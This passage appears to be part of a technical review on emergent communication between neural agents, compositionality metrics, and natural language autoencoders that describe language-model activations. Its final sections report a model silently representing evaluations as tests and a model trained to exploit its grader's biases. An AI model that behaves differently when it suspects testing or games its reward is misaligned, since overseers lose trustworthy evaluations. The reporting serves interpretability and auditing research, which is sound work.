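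The agents' code therefore works on inputs that contain no objects. Bouchacourt and Baroni go further and describe the representations as "not capturing conceptual properties at all". Their own table makes that doubtful, because to score 83 per cent when the receiver sees a different beaver, the agents must use something that photographs of beavers have in common, even if only the colour of the water. A linear probe trained to predict the kind of object from the sender's representation would have measured how much of this information survived.

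### A symbol that depends on the other picture

The sender sees both pictures, and its network combines them entry by entry, so it can easily learn to compare them. Suppose it looks at a single number in each representation and sends "higher" or "lower" to describe the target's number relative to the other picture's. If the target's number is 0.2, the sender sends "higher" when the other number is 0.1 and "lower" when it is 0.3. The symbol for a given picture therefore depends on the other picture, but the receiver can always find the target as long as the two vectors differ in that number, even if they are noise.

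As evidence that the sender compares the two vectors, Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target in 1,000 pairs of noise vectors. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of pairs. But this would happen under any code that works, because the receiver has the same two vectors before and after the swap and can identify the new target only if the symbol changes. A better test would keep the target and replace the other vector, since a symbol that describes the target alone would then stay the same.

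There is stronger evidence in the earlier results of Lazaridou and colleagues. Some of their senders used only two symbols and still succeeded 99 per cent of the time. If a symbol depends on the target alone, *V* symbols and *N* candidates allow an accuracy of at most

$$\frac{V}{N}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{V}\right)^{N}\right]$$

because the receiver has to guess whenever another candidate would have received the same symbol. For two symbols and two candidates, this is 75 per cent. Those senders must have been comparing the pictures.

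Comparison also explains how such symbols could look meaningful. The purity of the two-symbol codes was 15 points above chance, and Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that the symbols roughly separated living from non-living things. If animals tend to have high values on the number that the sender compares, an animal will usually be "higher" than whatever is next to it, so the symbol for "higher" will correlate with animals even though it doesn't mean "animal".

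Agents can also communicate about noise when the sender cannot compare images. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues, 2024), the sender saw only the target, represented by frozen DINOv2 features. The agents' representations again drifted from the input while growing more alike, and the agents again communicated about noise at better than chance. Adding a penalty for drift kept the representations close to DINOv2's, but the agents still succeeded on noise. Closeness to a good encoder's features therefore does not guarantee that the messages use the intended features.

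Their results also make topographic similarity harder to interpret. Across training runs without the penalty, topographic similarity correlated at 0.84 with the RSA score between the two agents. A change in training that makes a code look more structured may therefore just have made the agents' representations more alike.

### Different views of the target

The simplest remedy is to make low-level detail useless. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) trained a sender and receiver, including their image networks, to pick one photograph out of 128 using a single symbol. In some runs, each agent saw its own randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred version of each photograph.

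| Training | Photographs | Noise images |
|---|---|---|
| Identical views, separate image networks | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Identical views, shared image network | 92.8% | 84.7% |
| Different views, separate image networks | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Different views, shared image network | 82.2% | 0.8% |

Giving the agents different views reduced their accuracy on noise to chance, which is 0.8 per cent. It also lowered their accuracy on photographs by about ten points. Choosing between the codes by accuracy on photographs would therefore have favoured the worse ones, which were learned without different views.

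Dessì and colleagues caution that failing on noise does not prove that the symbols have meanings humans would recognize, so they also compared the symbols with the photographs' object labels. When the agents saw identical views, the symbols were significantly related to the labels if the agents had separate networks, but not if they shared one. The agents with separate networks were nevertheless right 43.4 per cent of the time on noise. Success on noise shows that a code can work without objects, but the messages may still contain some information about objects.

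### A shared code for seven frozen networks

In *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023, final version 2025), Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues asked whether encoders of different designs can learn a common code. They added small trainable layers for sending and receiving to seven frozen image networks, including VGG. The sender saw only the target and sent 64 real numbers. The receiver compared them with its own representations of 64 candidates and picked the closest.

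The table gives accuracy when both agents use the same network, when they use different ones, and when all seven networks learn one code together. In the last two rows, the message is a single symbol out of 256. Chance accuracy is 1.6 per cent, except in the third row, where it is 3.1 per cent.

| Test | Same network | Different networks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar categories | 98.6% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
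| New categories | 94.8% | 82.2% | 72.2% |
| Candidates all from one category | 47.4% | 48.6% | 36.5% |
| Familiar categories, one symbol | 78.2% | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| New categories, one symbol | 43.2% | 29.1% | 25.8% |

The first column is weak evidence about content. Both agents see the same photograph through the same network, so their features for the target are identical, and almost any shared way of compressing them would let the receiver find the match. The 99.2 per cent achieved by agents with different networks is more impressive, because they have to relate two unlike sets of features. But they still see the same photograph and can match it on background or colour.

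The 52 new categories, such as trees and professions, were very different from anything in the communication training. Accuracy fell but stayed high, whereas accuracy in Kaszyński's category game was close to chance on new classes. The third row shows how much accuracy depends on the wrong candidates. Telling one magpie from 31 other magpies takes more detail than telling it from swans and bullfrogs, and the training rarely required that detail. Denamganaï (2026) makes the general point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the candidates a receiver chooses from determine which distinctions a message has to convey.

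Mahaut and colleagues added new networks to a trained pair or population by freezing the existing agents and training only the newcomer's communication layers. With 64-number messages, every newcomer reached at least 90 per cent, and did so faster than the whole population learned a code from scratch. Four other networks, not used in the earlier experiments, were above 95 per cent after one pass through the data.

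Single symbols did worse throughout, which Mahaut and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of training through a discrete channel. The number of symbols also limits accuracy. By the formula above, 256 symbols and 64 candidates allow at most 88.6 per cent, so for agents with the same network, about half the gap between 78.2 and 98.6 per cent was unavoidable. With 8,192 symbols the limit is 99.6 per cent, but the population reached only 78.5, probably because of the difficulty of training. Longer messages of up to ten symbols never did better than chance. Training with real numbers and discretizing later didn't work either, since rounding each number in a message to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy almost to chance.

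### What the shared code contains

All the agents trained by Mahaut and colleagues performed at chance on images of Gaussian noise. Mahaut and colleagues conclude that the messages are not just about low-level features, but their test is easier to pass than the original one. Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced the features with random vectors, which are all very different from each other because they have thousands of entries. Mahaut and colleagues instead passed noise images through the frozen networks. These images look much alike, and networks trained on photographs probably give them similar features, so the agents may have failed because the features were too hard to tell apart. Measuring the distances between these features would settle this, as would repeating the test with noise in place of the features.

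The tests with altered photographs are also ambiguous. Blurring the images lowered accuracy much more than resizing them or removing or changing their colours. Mahaut and colleagues point out that people, too, have more trouble recognizing a blurred object than a grey one. But blurring also destroys fine texture, a low-level feature, and reduces the information that the frozen encoder can extract and pass to the sender. To interpret the result, one would need to know how much the same blur impaired the encoders' own object recognition.

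The receivers' mistakes are more informative. In one pair of agents the researchers examined, most of the wrongly chosen pictures belonged to the same category as the target. Each round had 63 wrong candidates drawn from 1,000 categories, so only about 6 per cent of rounds included a wrong picture from the target's category, and a receiver would rarely choose one by accident. In one round, the target was a drawing of a rocket and the receiver chose a photograph of a rocket, which is hard to explain by colour or texture.

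Mahaut and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, in effect a linear probe, to name the 52 new categories from one sender's messages. It was right between 77 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the sender, and worked about as well on messages from other senders in the population without retraining. The messages clearly contain information about categories, but it is unclear how much of that is due to communication, because six of the seven encoders had learned from labelled objects. A random compression of the encoders' features to 64 numbers might allow a similar score, but Mahaut and colleagues don't report that baseline.

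A sparse autoencoder gave more mixed evidence about the content. One of its entries responded to black dogs of several breeds on white backgrounds, including one in a drawing. In photographs of scenery, the same entry responded to dark objects against snow or tablecloths. It seems to combine colour and background with the kind of object.

When Mahaut and colleagues gave the two agents different views by altering the photographs as Dessì and colleagues had, accuracy on new categories fell from 82.2 to 53.1 per cent when the agents used different networks. They suggest that pretrained encoders already ignore most low-level detail, and that the small trainable layers cannot adapt to the changes. They may be right, but accuracy was the wrong measure, because different views also lowered accuracy in Dessì and colleagues' experiments while improving the code. *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous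 Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own view of an image, even when both use the same frozen DINOv2, and measures how well the message predicts visual features after a correction for chance.

### A receiver that sees no pictures

Even with a sender that sees only the target, a receiver that can look at the candidates leaves the code very free. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, prove this for games in which the candidates are independent random draws. With two candidates, the best sender is one that minimizes

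$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

where *P*(*m*) is how often it sends message *m*. Nothing in this expression depends on which inputs share a message. Any code that uses all messages equally often is optimal, even one that assigns inputs to messages at random, provided the receiver can learn the assignment.

If the receiver has to reconstruct the input from the message alone, the best sender minimizes

$$\sum_m P(m)\,\mathrm{Var}[X \mid m]$$

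so inputs that share a message should be close together. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code *semantically consistent* if two inputs with the same message are more alike, on average, than two random inputs. They prove that every optimal code in the reconstruction game has this property, as long as the receiver can be any function and at least one consistent code is available to the sender.

Suppose four balls have elasticities 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a sender has two messages to describe them. One code groups 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, while another groups 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. A receiver using either code can pick the target out of two random candidates 75 per cent of the time. If the receiver has to reconstruct the elasticity instead, the first code leaves a variance of 0.25 and the second leaves 1.25, the same as with no message.

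In practice, the codes that networks learn are not random. In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, Ben Zion and colleagues compared the variance among pictures that shared a message with the variance under a random assignment. It was 48 per cent lower for agents trained to reconstruct the picture and 18 per cent lower for agents trained to pick the target. Once more, the agents with the less orderly code were far more accurate. They picked the target out of 41 candidates 62 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for the agents trained on reconstruction.

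Kaszyński's comparison game is one of the safer designs in this respect, since his receiver gets only the messages. If the receiver has to pick the more elastic of two balls with different elasticities, it answers correctly 83 per cent of the time with the first of the two codes above and only 50 per cent with the second. The game also provides separate views, because he varied the ball's colour, starting position and lighting independently of its physical properties. A noise test would make little sense in this game, since a clip of random pixels has no elasticity to compare.

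## Emergent languages, compositional structure and generalisation

The case for testing representations through messages rests on the assumption that information becomes reusable when each factor has its own part of the message. In Kaszyński's physics experiment the benefit was small: accuracy on held-out combinations was 79.3 per cent in compositional runs and 75.9 per cent in the others. "Reusable" can mean that a receiver understands messages about new combinations, that a new receiver learns the code quickly, or that a researcher can read one factor at a known position. Experiments on *emergent languages*, the codes that senders and receivers develop in training, show that these abilities do not always occur together.

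### New combinations

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues, who devised PosDis for it. In their reconstruction game, each input has two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender receives a one-hot vector for each attribute and sends a fixed-length message, which the receiver uses to identify the value of every attribute. Each pair of agents was trained on 90 per cent of the possible inputs and tested on the rest. The results included only pairs that were more than 99.9 per cent accurate on the training inputs.

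Accuracy on new combinations depended mostly on the number of possible inputs, with a rank correlation of 0.86. With two attributes of ten values each, accuracy was zero regardless of network size. Accuracy also depended on what share of the possible combinations the inputs covered. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the number of inputs at 10,000 but increased the number of values per attribute, accuracy fell from 92.7 per cent with 100 values to 66.7 per cent with 140 and 22.8 per cent with 200.

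The agents failed even though the sender's input was well structured. It encoded each attribute as a separate one-hot vector, the additive, perpendicular arrangement that Uselis and colleagues found ideal for linear probes. In the grid with 200 values, the agents saw each value with about 45 values of the other attribute and still failed on more than three quarters of the new combinations. Anyone judging the input by the messages could have wrongly concluded that it mixed the two attributes together.

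Kaszyński's grid has 25 combinations, far fewer than the 625 inputs at which generalizing languages appeared in this game, but his messages still worked well for new combinations. His task was easier because the receivers only had to compare values that have a natural order. He also kept replacing the receivers.

### Sufficient or necessary

Chaabouni and colleagues show that a language need not be compositional to handle new combinations, at least as they measure compositionality. With two attributes of 100 values each and messages of three symbols, languages that were over 98 per cent accurate on new combinations had PosDis scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64.

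They analysed two of these languages by shuffling symbols between messages. Both languages gave more than 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations. In the one with a PosDis of 0.70, the receiver could name the first attribute 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68 per cent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguities in both attributes. In the other language, with a PosDis of 0.05, the receiver could not name either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time from any single symbol, so the code was not addressable even though it extended to new combinations.

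Chaabouni and colleagues also make the stronger claim that compositionality and accuracy on new combinations are uncorrelated. Of the 141 settings they tested separately, only four showed a significant correlation for any of three compositionality measures. But they usually ran each setting ten times, and with ten runs a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to pass their threshold of *p* < 0.01. Accuracy probably also varied little within many settings, since small input sets led to failure and large ones to near-perfect scores. They could easily have missed a moderate correlation, so the individual counterexamples are better evidence.

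There is fairly good evidence that compositionality, as measured by PosDis, is sufficient for generalisation. Across all settings, 90 per cent of the languages with a PosDis above 0.5 were more than 80 per cent accurate on new combinations, compared with only 11 per cent of those with a topographic similarity above 0.5. Some of this contrast may come from the settings, because topographic similarity was higher with smaller channels, which can carry only small input sets. Chaabouni and colleagues don't give the share for languages with a low PosDis, so it is unclear how much a high score adds. The 90 per cent figure also covers only pairs that had mastered the training inputs, which a high PosDis alone does not guarantee.

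### Teaching the language to a new receiver

The benefit of compositional structure was clearer when the receiver was new. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the senders from successful pairs and trained new receivers from scratch on their messages. This extends Li and Bowling's experiment, which used languages they had written themselves.

For messages of three symbols out of 100, the rank correlation between PosDis and learning speed was 0.87 when the new receiver had the same design as the old one, 0.71 when it was a much smaller network, and 0.35 when it was a different type of network. For the same three receivers, the correlations between PosDis and accuracy on new combinations were 0.80, 0.55 and 0.50, respectively. Topographic similarity gave almost the same figures, so the advantage isn't limited to codes with one attribute per position. With messages of twelve symbols, the correlations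 were much weaker and some disappeared.

The original receiver adapted to the code as the code developed, so it could interpret even a tangled one. A new receiver has to learn the code from examples, as in Kaszyński's reuse tests, and one would expect a compositional code to help with this.

### Synonyms and free word order

Later work questions whether the low-scoring languages lacked compositional structure. In the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*, which includes a 2023 paper written with Kenny Smith, Conklin (2025) argues that PosDis and topographic similarity measure regularity rather than compositionality. English, for example, is compositional even though it has synonyms, words with several meanings, some freedom of word order, and forms such as "went" that fuse a verb with its tense.

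The effect on PosDis is easy to see in the plain code for the 25 balls. Suppose every elasticity and every friction has two interchangeable symbols, and the lighting determines which one the sender uses. Each symbol still identifies its factor with certainty and carries 2.32 bits about it, but the symbol's entropy rises to 3.32 bits. PosDis as Chaabouni and colleagues define it falls from 1 to 0.70, although the code is as easy to read as a dictionary with synonyms. (Kaszyński's version, which divides by the mutual information, stays at 1.)

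In the experiment, a sender used messages of up to six letters to describe 15,625 simple sentences, made from 25 subjects, 25 verbs and 25 objects. There was an ordinary test set and a harder one, whose combinations were chosen to differ strongly from those in training. The smallest networks were 97.5 per cent accurate on the ordinary test and 72.9 per cent on the hard one, with a PosDis of 0.24. The largest were 97.5 per cent accurate on the ordinary test and 81.3 per cent on the hard one, with a PosDis of 0.08. Network size had no significant effect on accuracy in the hard test, but larger networks clearly developed less regular languages.

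Regularity predicted accuracy on the hard test early in training. The relationship faded as the languages improved, which suggests that a language needs some regularity to generalize but benefits little from more. That would also explain why Chaabouni and colleagues, who looked only at fully trained agents, found so few correlations. However, Conklin notes that every language in the experiment remained highly variable. On a scale from 0 for a perfectly regular language to 1 for a random one, the lowest score was 0.43, so the relationship might return among more regular languages.

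Part of the disagreement is about the word "compositional". Conklin and Smith treat success on new combinations as the sign that a language is compositional, so by their definition every language that generalizes is compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues had considered and rejected that definition because it doesn't explain how a language generalizes. Both sides agree that languages with a low PosDis can handle new combinations. The stricter sense is the one that matters to someone who wants to read friction from a known part of a message. A language with free word order and many homonyms would be a poor interface for that purpose, even if one calls it compositional.

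Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, go further and suggest that there was probably never a real mismatch between neural networks and humans. They attribute the 2020 result to the use of topographic similarity, but Chaabouni and colleagues got the same result with PosDis and a third measure. They also cite experiments in which humans, small recurrent networks and the language model GPT-3 all learned more structured artificial languages better and generalised them better to new items. Researchers had prepared those languages, so the finding supports the advantage for new receivers but doesn't show that agents need such structure in a code they develop themselves. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of codes developed by humans and language models, reports synonymy, homonymy and word-order freedom alongside topographic similarity.

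### Linear probes after training through messages

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, used messages as a training method, whereas the studies above examined the messages themselves. They then applied linear probes to the learned representations. (The first author is not the Xu who defined usable information.) Their models are *autoencoders*, which learn without labels by compressing an image through a bottleneck and reconstructing it.

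One family of autoencoders aims at *disentanglement*, with each number in the bottleneck standing for one factor. The β-VAE maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

where *x* is the image and *z* the numbers in the bottleneck. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second measures how far the encoder's output for an image, *q*, departs from a fixed distribution *p* that is the same for all images, so a large β limits how much *z* can reveal about the image. The β-TCVAE applies the weight β only to the part of this penalty that measures statistical dependence between the entries of *z*. In the message-trained model, a sender and a receiver take the place of these ten numbers, and the message has up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 128 to 512.

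Xu and colleagues used two image collections. dSprites has about 184,000 images of simple two-dimensional shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position. MPI3D-Real has over a million images of a real robot arm holding an object, with seven factors that vary. They trained each model on a random 10 per cent of the images and froze it. They then trained linear readouts, using classifiers for some factors and regressions for others, on just 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled images. They tested the readouts on the other 90 per cent of the images, whose combinations of factor values were new.

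The table shows results on dSprites for the message-trained model and a β-VAE with β = 0. The probes take as input the activations of the layer before the bottleneck, the bottleneck, or the layer after it.

| Layer | β-VAE, accuracy | β-VAE, R² | Messages, accuracy | Messages, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 84.3% | 0.84 | 90.6% | 0.85 |
| Bottleneck | 71.0% | 0.63 | 38.8% | 0.10 |
| After | 97.9% | 0.74 | 99.9% | 0.98 |

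In both models, the bottleneck was the worst place to probe, although the designers expected to find separate factors there. The difference was especially large for messages, where R² rose from 0.10 at the bottleneck to 0.98 in the layer after it. That layer belongs to the receiver and gets all its information from the symbols, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot contain more about the image than they do. The receiver had converted the information into a form that a linear probe could read, as a decoder would for encoder C.

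The probe's poor score on the symbols may partly reflect their input format, which Xu and colleagues don't specify. If each symbol was given as an arbitrary number instead of a one-hot vector, the probe would fail even if each symbol stood for one factor. Boosted trees can handle arbitrary numbers and did better on the symbols, but their R² was only 0.57, compared with 0.96 on the receiver's layer. It therefore seems unlikely that each symbol stood for one factor, even though training through messages produced a representation from which linear probes could recover the factors almost perfectly.

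### Scores that fail to predict

Xu and colleagues then asked whether measures of compositional structure would have identified the best models. For the β-VAE and β-TCVAE, they used four common disentanglement scores. A larger β tended to raise these scores but made the probes less accurate on new combinations, and in most cases β = 0 was best. None of the four scores correlated positively with the probes' performance on dSprites, and one had a weak positive correlation on MPI3D-Real.

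For the message-trained models, the rank correlation between topographic similarity and performance was below 0.5 on both datasets. That is too weak to choose a model by, though it doesn't rule out a relationship. The correlation was stronger for the receiver's layer than for the layer before the message. If the goal is good performance on new combinations, Xu and colleagues recommend testing it directly.

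Setting β to 0 removes the penalty meant to separate the factors, so the strongest competitor in the comparison between messages and disentanglement was in effect an ordinary autoencoder. The message-trained model beat it. With 100 or 500 labels, the receiver's layer gave the best results on dSprites for both classification and regression. On MPI3D-Real, its lead over the β-VAE grew when Xu and colleagues halved the number of unlabelled training images.

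It is less clear that the discrete, language-like format caused the gain. During training, the sender sampled symbols from its probability distribution. When Xu and colleagues fixed the message length and made the sender always choose the most probable symbol, performance dropped considerably, so random variation in the messages contributed to the gain. The message-trained model also used recurrent networks around its bottleneck, whereas the others used ordinary layers. Comparing it with a recurrent model that passes on real numbers with added noise would show what the symbols contribute. Raw pixels would be another useful baseline, given how well Kutluozen and colleagues could read positions from them.

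The test combinations were not very new either. An image in dSprites has 78 neighbours that differ from it in a single factor. Because the training set holds 10 per cent of all images, it contains about eight of these neighbours on average. Novelty also seems to have hardly mattered in Xu and colleagues' results. The probe on the receiver's layer was 99.99 per cent accurate on images that the model had seen in training but the probe had not, and 99.94 per cent accurate on new combinations. For the β-VAE's first layer, the figures were 84.8 and 84.3 per cent. The experiment therefore mainly measures how few labels a linear probe needs. Withholding every image with a given pair of values, such as a heart on the left, would be a harder test of whether the factors are separate.

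The follow-up paper *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (Elberg, del Rio and colleagues, 2025) applied trained readouts to the messages themselves instead of the receiver's layer. It also used DCI, one of the four disentanglement scores, which rates how far each part of a representation helps to predict only one factor. On 3D Shapes, the messages had a DCI of 0.112 and the β-TCVAE 0.043, on a scale up to 1. But the readout classified factors correctly 45.3 per cent of the time from the messages, compared with 72.1 per cent from the β-TCVAE. On MPI3D, the messages again had a higher DCI and were slightly behind on classification, though their average error on numerical factors was about a third lower. Elberg and colleagues describe this as a possible trade-off between interpretability and usefulness, but the messages' DCI scores were so close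 to zero that they weren't very interpretable by that measure either.

Sending information through a message does not always help networks generalise. In *Compositional Properties of Emergent Languages in Deep Learning* by Keresztury and Bruni (2020), networks answered questions about the arrangement of letters in a picture, such as whether one letter was above another. A single network did better on unfamiliar pairs of letters than a sender and receiver did. In a related game, the receiver picked the right picture about 90 per cent of the time, but classifiers could not tell from the messages which letters were present.

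### Two frozen language models

In all these experiments, the agents developed a code through changes to their weights. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (September 2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, had two language models from different companies develop a code with their weights frozen. GLM-5 was the sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash the receiver. Each had its own optimizer, a program that used a third language model to rewrite the agent's instructions based on its successes and failures. The agents also had access to up to 19 earlier rounds.

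In the first game, an object is a string of four letters with eight possible values each, and a message has twelve symbols from an alphabet of two, which leaves exactly three symbols for each letter. The receiver chooses among eight candidates, so chance is 12.5 per cent. A receiver without the code would reach 58.9 per cent by using repeated letters. With the optimized instructions and no view of earlier rounds, the receiver was right 90.6 per cent of the time on objects that had not occurred in training. PosDis was 0.853. In this game, a compositional code and success on new objects occurred together, as the 2020 results would suggest.

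The second game leaves no room for such a code. Its objects have three letters with six possible values, which would need nine symbols in separate blocks, and messages have only eight. There are still 256 messages for 216 objects, so a code is possible. One solution is to treat the letters as digits of a number in base six and send that number in binary. For the digits 3, 5 and 4, the number is

$$3 \cdot 36 + 5 \cdot 6 + 4 = 142$$

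which is 10001110 in binary. Changing one letter can change symbols anywhere in the message, and even a perfect version of this code has a PosDis of only 0.329.

The agents failed at first, reaching at most 11.2 per cent accuracy on new objects, where chance was 5 per cent. Anand and colleagues then penalized the sender for using one message for several objects, kept successful rounds in the receiver's view for longer, and optimized the sender before the receiver. With these changes, one of ten runs succeeded, with 87.8 per cent accuracy on new objects, while the other nine averaged 14.1 per cent. When a different language model rewrote the instructions, all four runs succeeded, averaging 87.3 per cent. These four runs used the same sender, so they are not independent evidence that a pair can develop a code that works on new objects from scratch.

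The successful receivers inferred the arithmetic behind the messages, which seemed so hard to do with the scrambled code for the 25 balls. Language models have an advantage here because their training covers number bases, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the codes' structure comes from that prior training. A small network trained from scratch might never find the rule. Whether a code with a low PosDis extends to new combinations therefore depends on the receiver, much as usable information depends on the class of readers.

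The failures also came more from the receiver than from the messages. In one unsuccessful run, the receiver's instructions divided the eight symbols into blocks of three, three and two, and the receiver looked for one letter in each, which assumed a compositional code that could not exist. When Anand and colleagues gave a receiver the sender's rule in words, without examples, its accuracy rose from 6.0 to 96.8 per cent.

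## Describing activations in text and rebuilding them

Anand and colleagues' agents had to invent a code, although both were language models and could have written English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic present a sender and receiver that communicate in English. The sender, or *verbalizer*, receives an *activation*, the vector that a language model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word), and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The receiver, or *reconstructor*, must rebuild the vector from those paragraphs alone. The researchers call the pair a natural language autoencoder.

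A description can run to almost 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can carry up to about 8,300 bits, compared with 18.6 bits in Kaszyński's longest messages. That is enough for almost any code, and the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be true or even readable.

### From summaries to reconstructions

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer that produced the activation. The activation replaces a token in the verbalizer's prompt. A copy that hasn't been trained for this responds with nonsense, so training begins with a *warm start*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize the features a language model would most need to predict what came next, ending with the role of the last token. The verbalizer learned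 to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

The next stage needs no summaries. The two modules learn to minimize

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, *z* is the description and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer has to produce discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement. In the versions for openly available models, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely. A further penalty, a KL divergence, helps to keep the text readable.

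The main score is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here *h̄* is the average activation, so FVE is an R² for the whole vector. It resembles the reverse R² of Kutluozen and colleagues, with a text replacing the list of factors and a language model replacing the linear map. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

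FVE weights each part of the activation by how much it varies. If the identity of the last token accounted for 60 per cent of the variance, a description that conveyed only that token could score 0.6. A fact that shifts the activation only slightly adds almost nothing to the score, even if it is the one a researcher cares about.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the content of the descriptions with five tests in which they knew something that the activation should contain. For each of three Claude models, the descriptions revealed this information more often as training went on, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers point out that a language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tests. The tests can therefore compare verbalizers,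 but they cannot show that a description reveals anything beyond the text.

Many details in the descriptions were false. For example, the verbalizer might name a king whom a passage about a royal dynasty never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such inventions *confabulations*. They had another model split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into claims and check each against the text. Of the claims about the theme, 64 per cent were true, compared with 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details such as quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

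These checks cover claims about the text the model was reading, but not the more interesting claims that attribute expectations or suspicions to the model, because there is no text to check those against.

### Editing a description to steer the model

One way to test such claims is to change a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, although the model had not yet written the second line, which normally ends in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the text. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break:

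$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}})$$

The number α sets the strength of the push. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions were garbled.

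The edit may only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem by using an edit that names neither answer. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random vector. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

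Unlike zeroing a symbol in Kaszyński's messages, these edits change what the original model does. But the vector Δ depends only on the two texts, so anyone could get a similar vector without the verbalizer by writing a paragraph about a rabbit and changing the rabbit to a mouse. The experiments are good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into directions that the model uses, and weaker evidence that the verbalizer described the original activation correctly. A useful control would apply the same edit to a rabbit text written for an unrelated activation. If that steered the couplet just as well, successful steering would be little evidence of the verbalizer's accuracy.

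### Findings that nobody had a label for

The main advantage over a probe is that nobody has to choose a property first. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data. A probe could have detected "the user's first language is Russian" only if someone had thought to train one for it.

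The warm start, however, partly determines what kind of thing the verbalizer describes. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports that almost all the descriptions of Gemma 3 12B's activations that its author read had the same three parts, which covered the type of document, a quoted phrase and the last token. This format is close to the one specified in the warm-start prompt.

In another application, the researchers did choose the property, which was whether Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. A grader looked for this in descriptions of 50 tokens per transcript. In 10 of 16 sets of evaluations, it found such a description for more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, it found such descriptions for two of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations. Steering the model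 towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe might detect the same thing.

When the property of interest is known, a linear probe often detects it more accurately than a text description does. Denamganaï cites a nearly identical system that Sviatoslav Chalnev developed independently. Its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained a small language model to keep certain words from the recent text linearly readable, then made a similar comparison. Depending on the setup, 44 to 63 per cent of the words the verbalizer reported had occurred in that text. For a probe that found the same share of the words that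 occurred, the figure was about 80 per cent.

A verbalizer also contains far more knowledge of its own than a linear probe does, which complicates one of the most impressive results. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it, using invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of those biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents given the verbalizer's descriptions could find it without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

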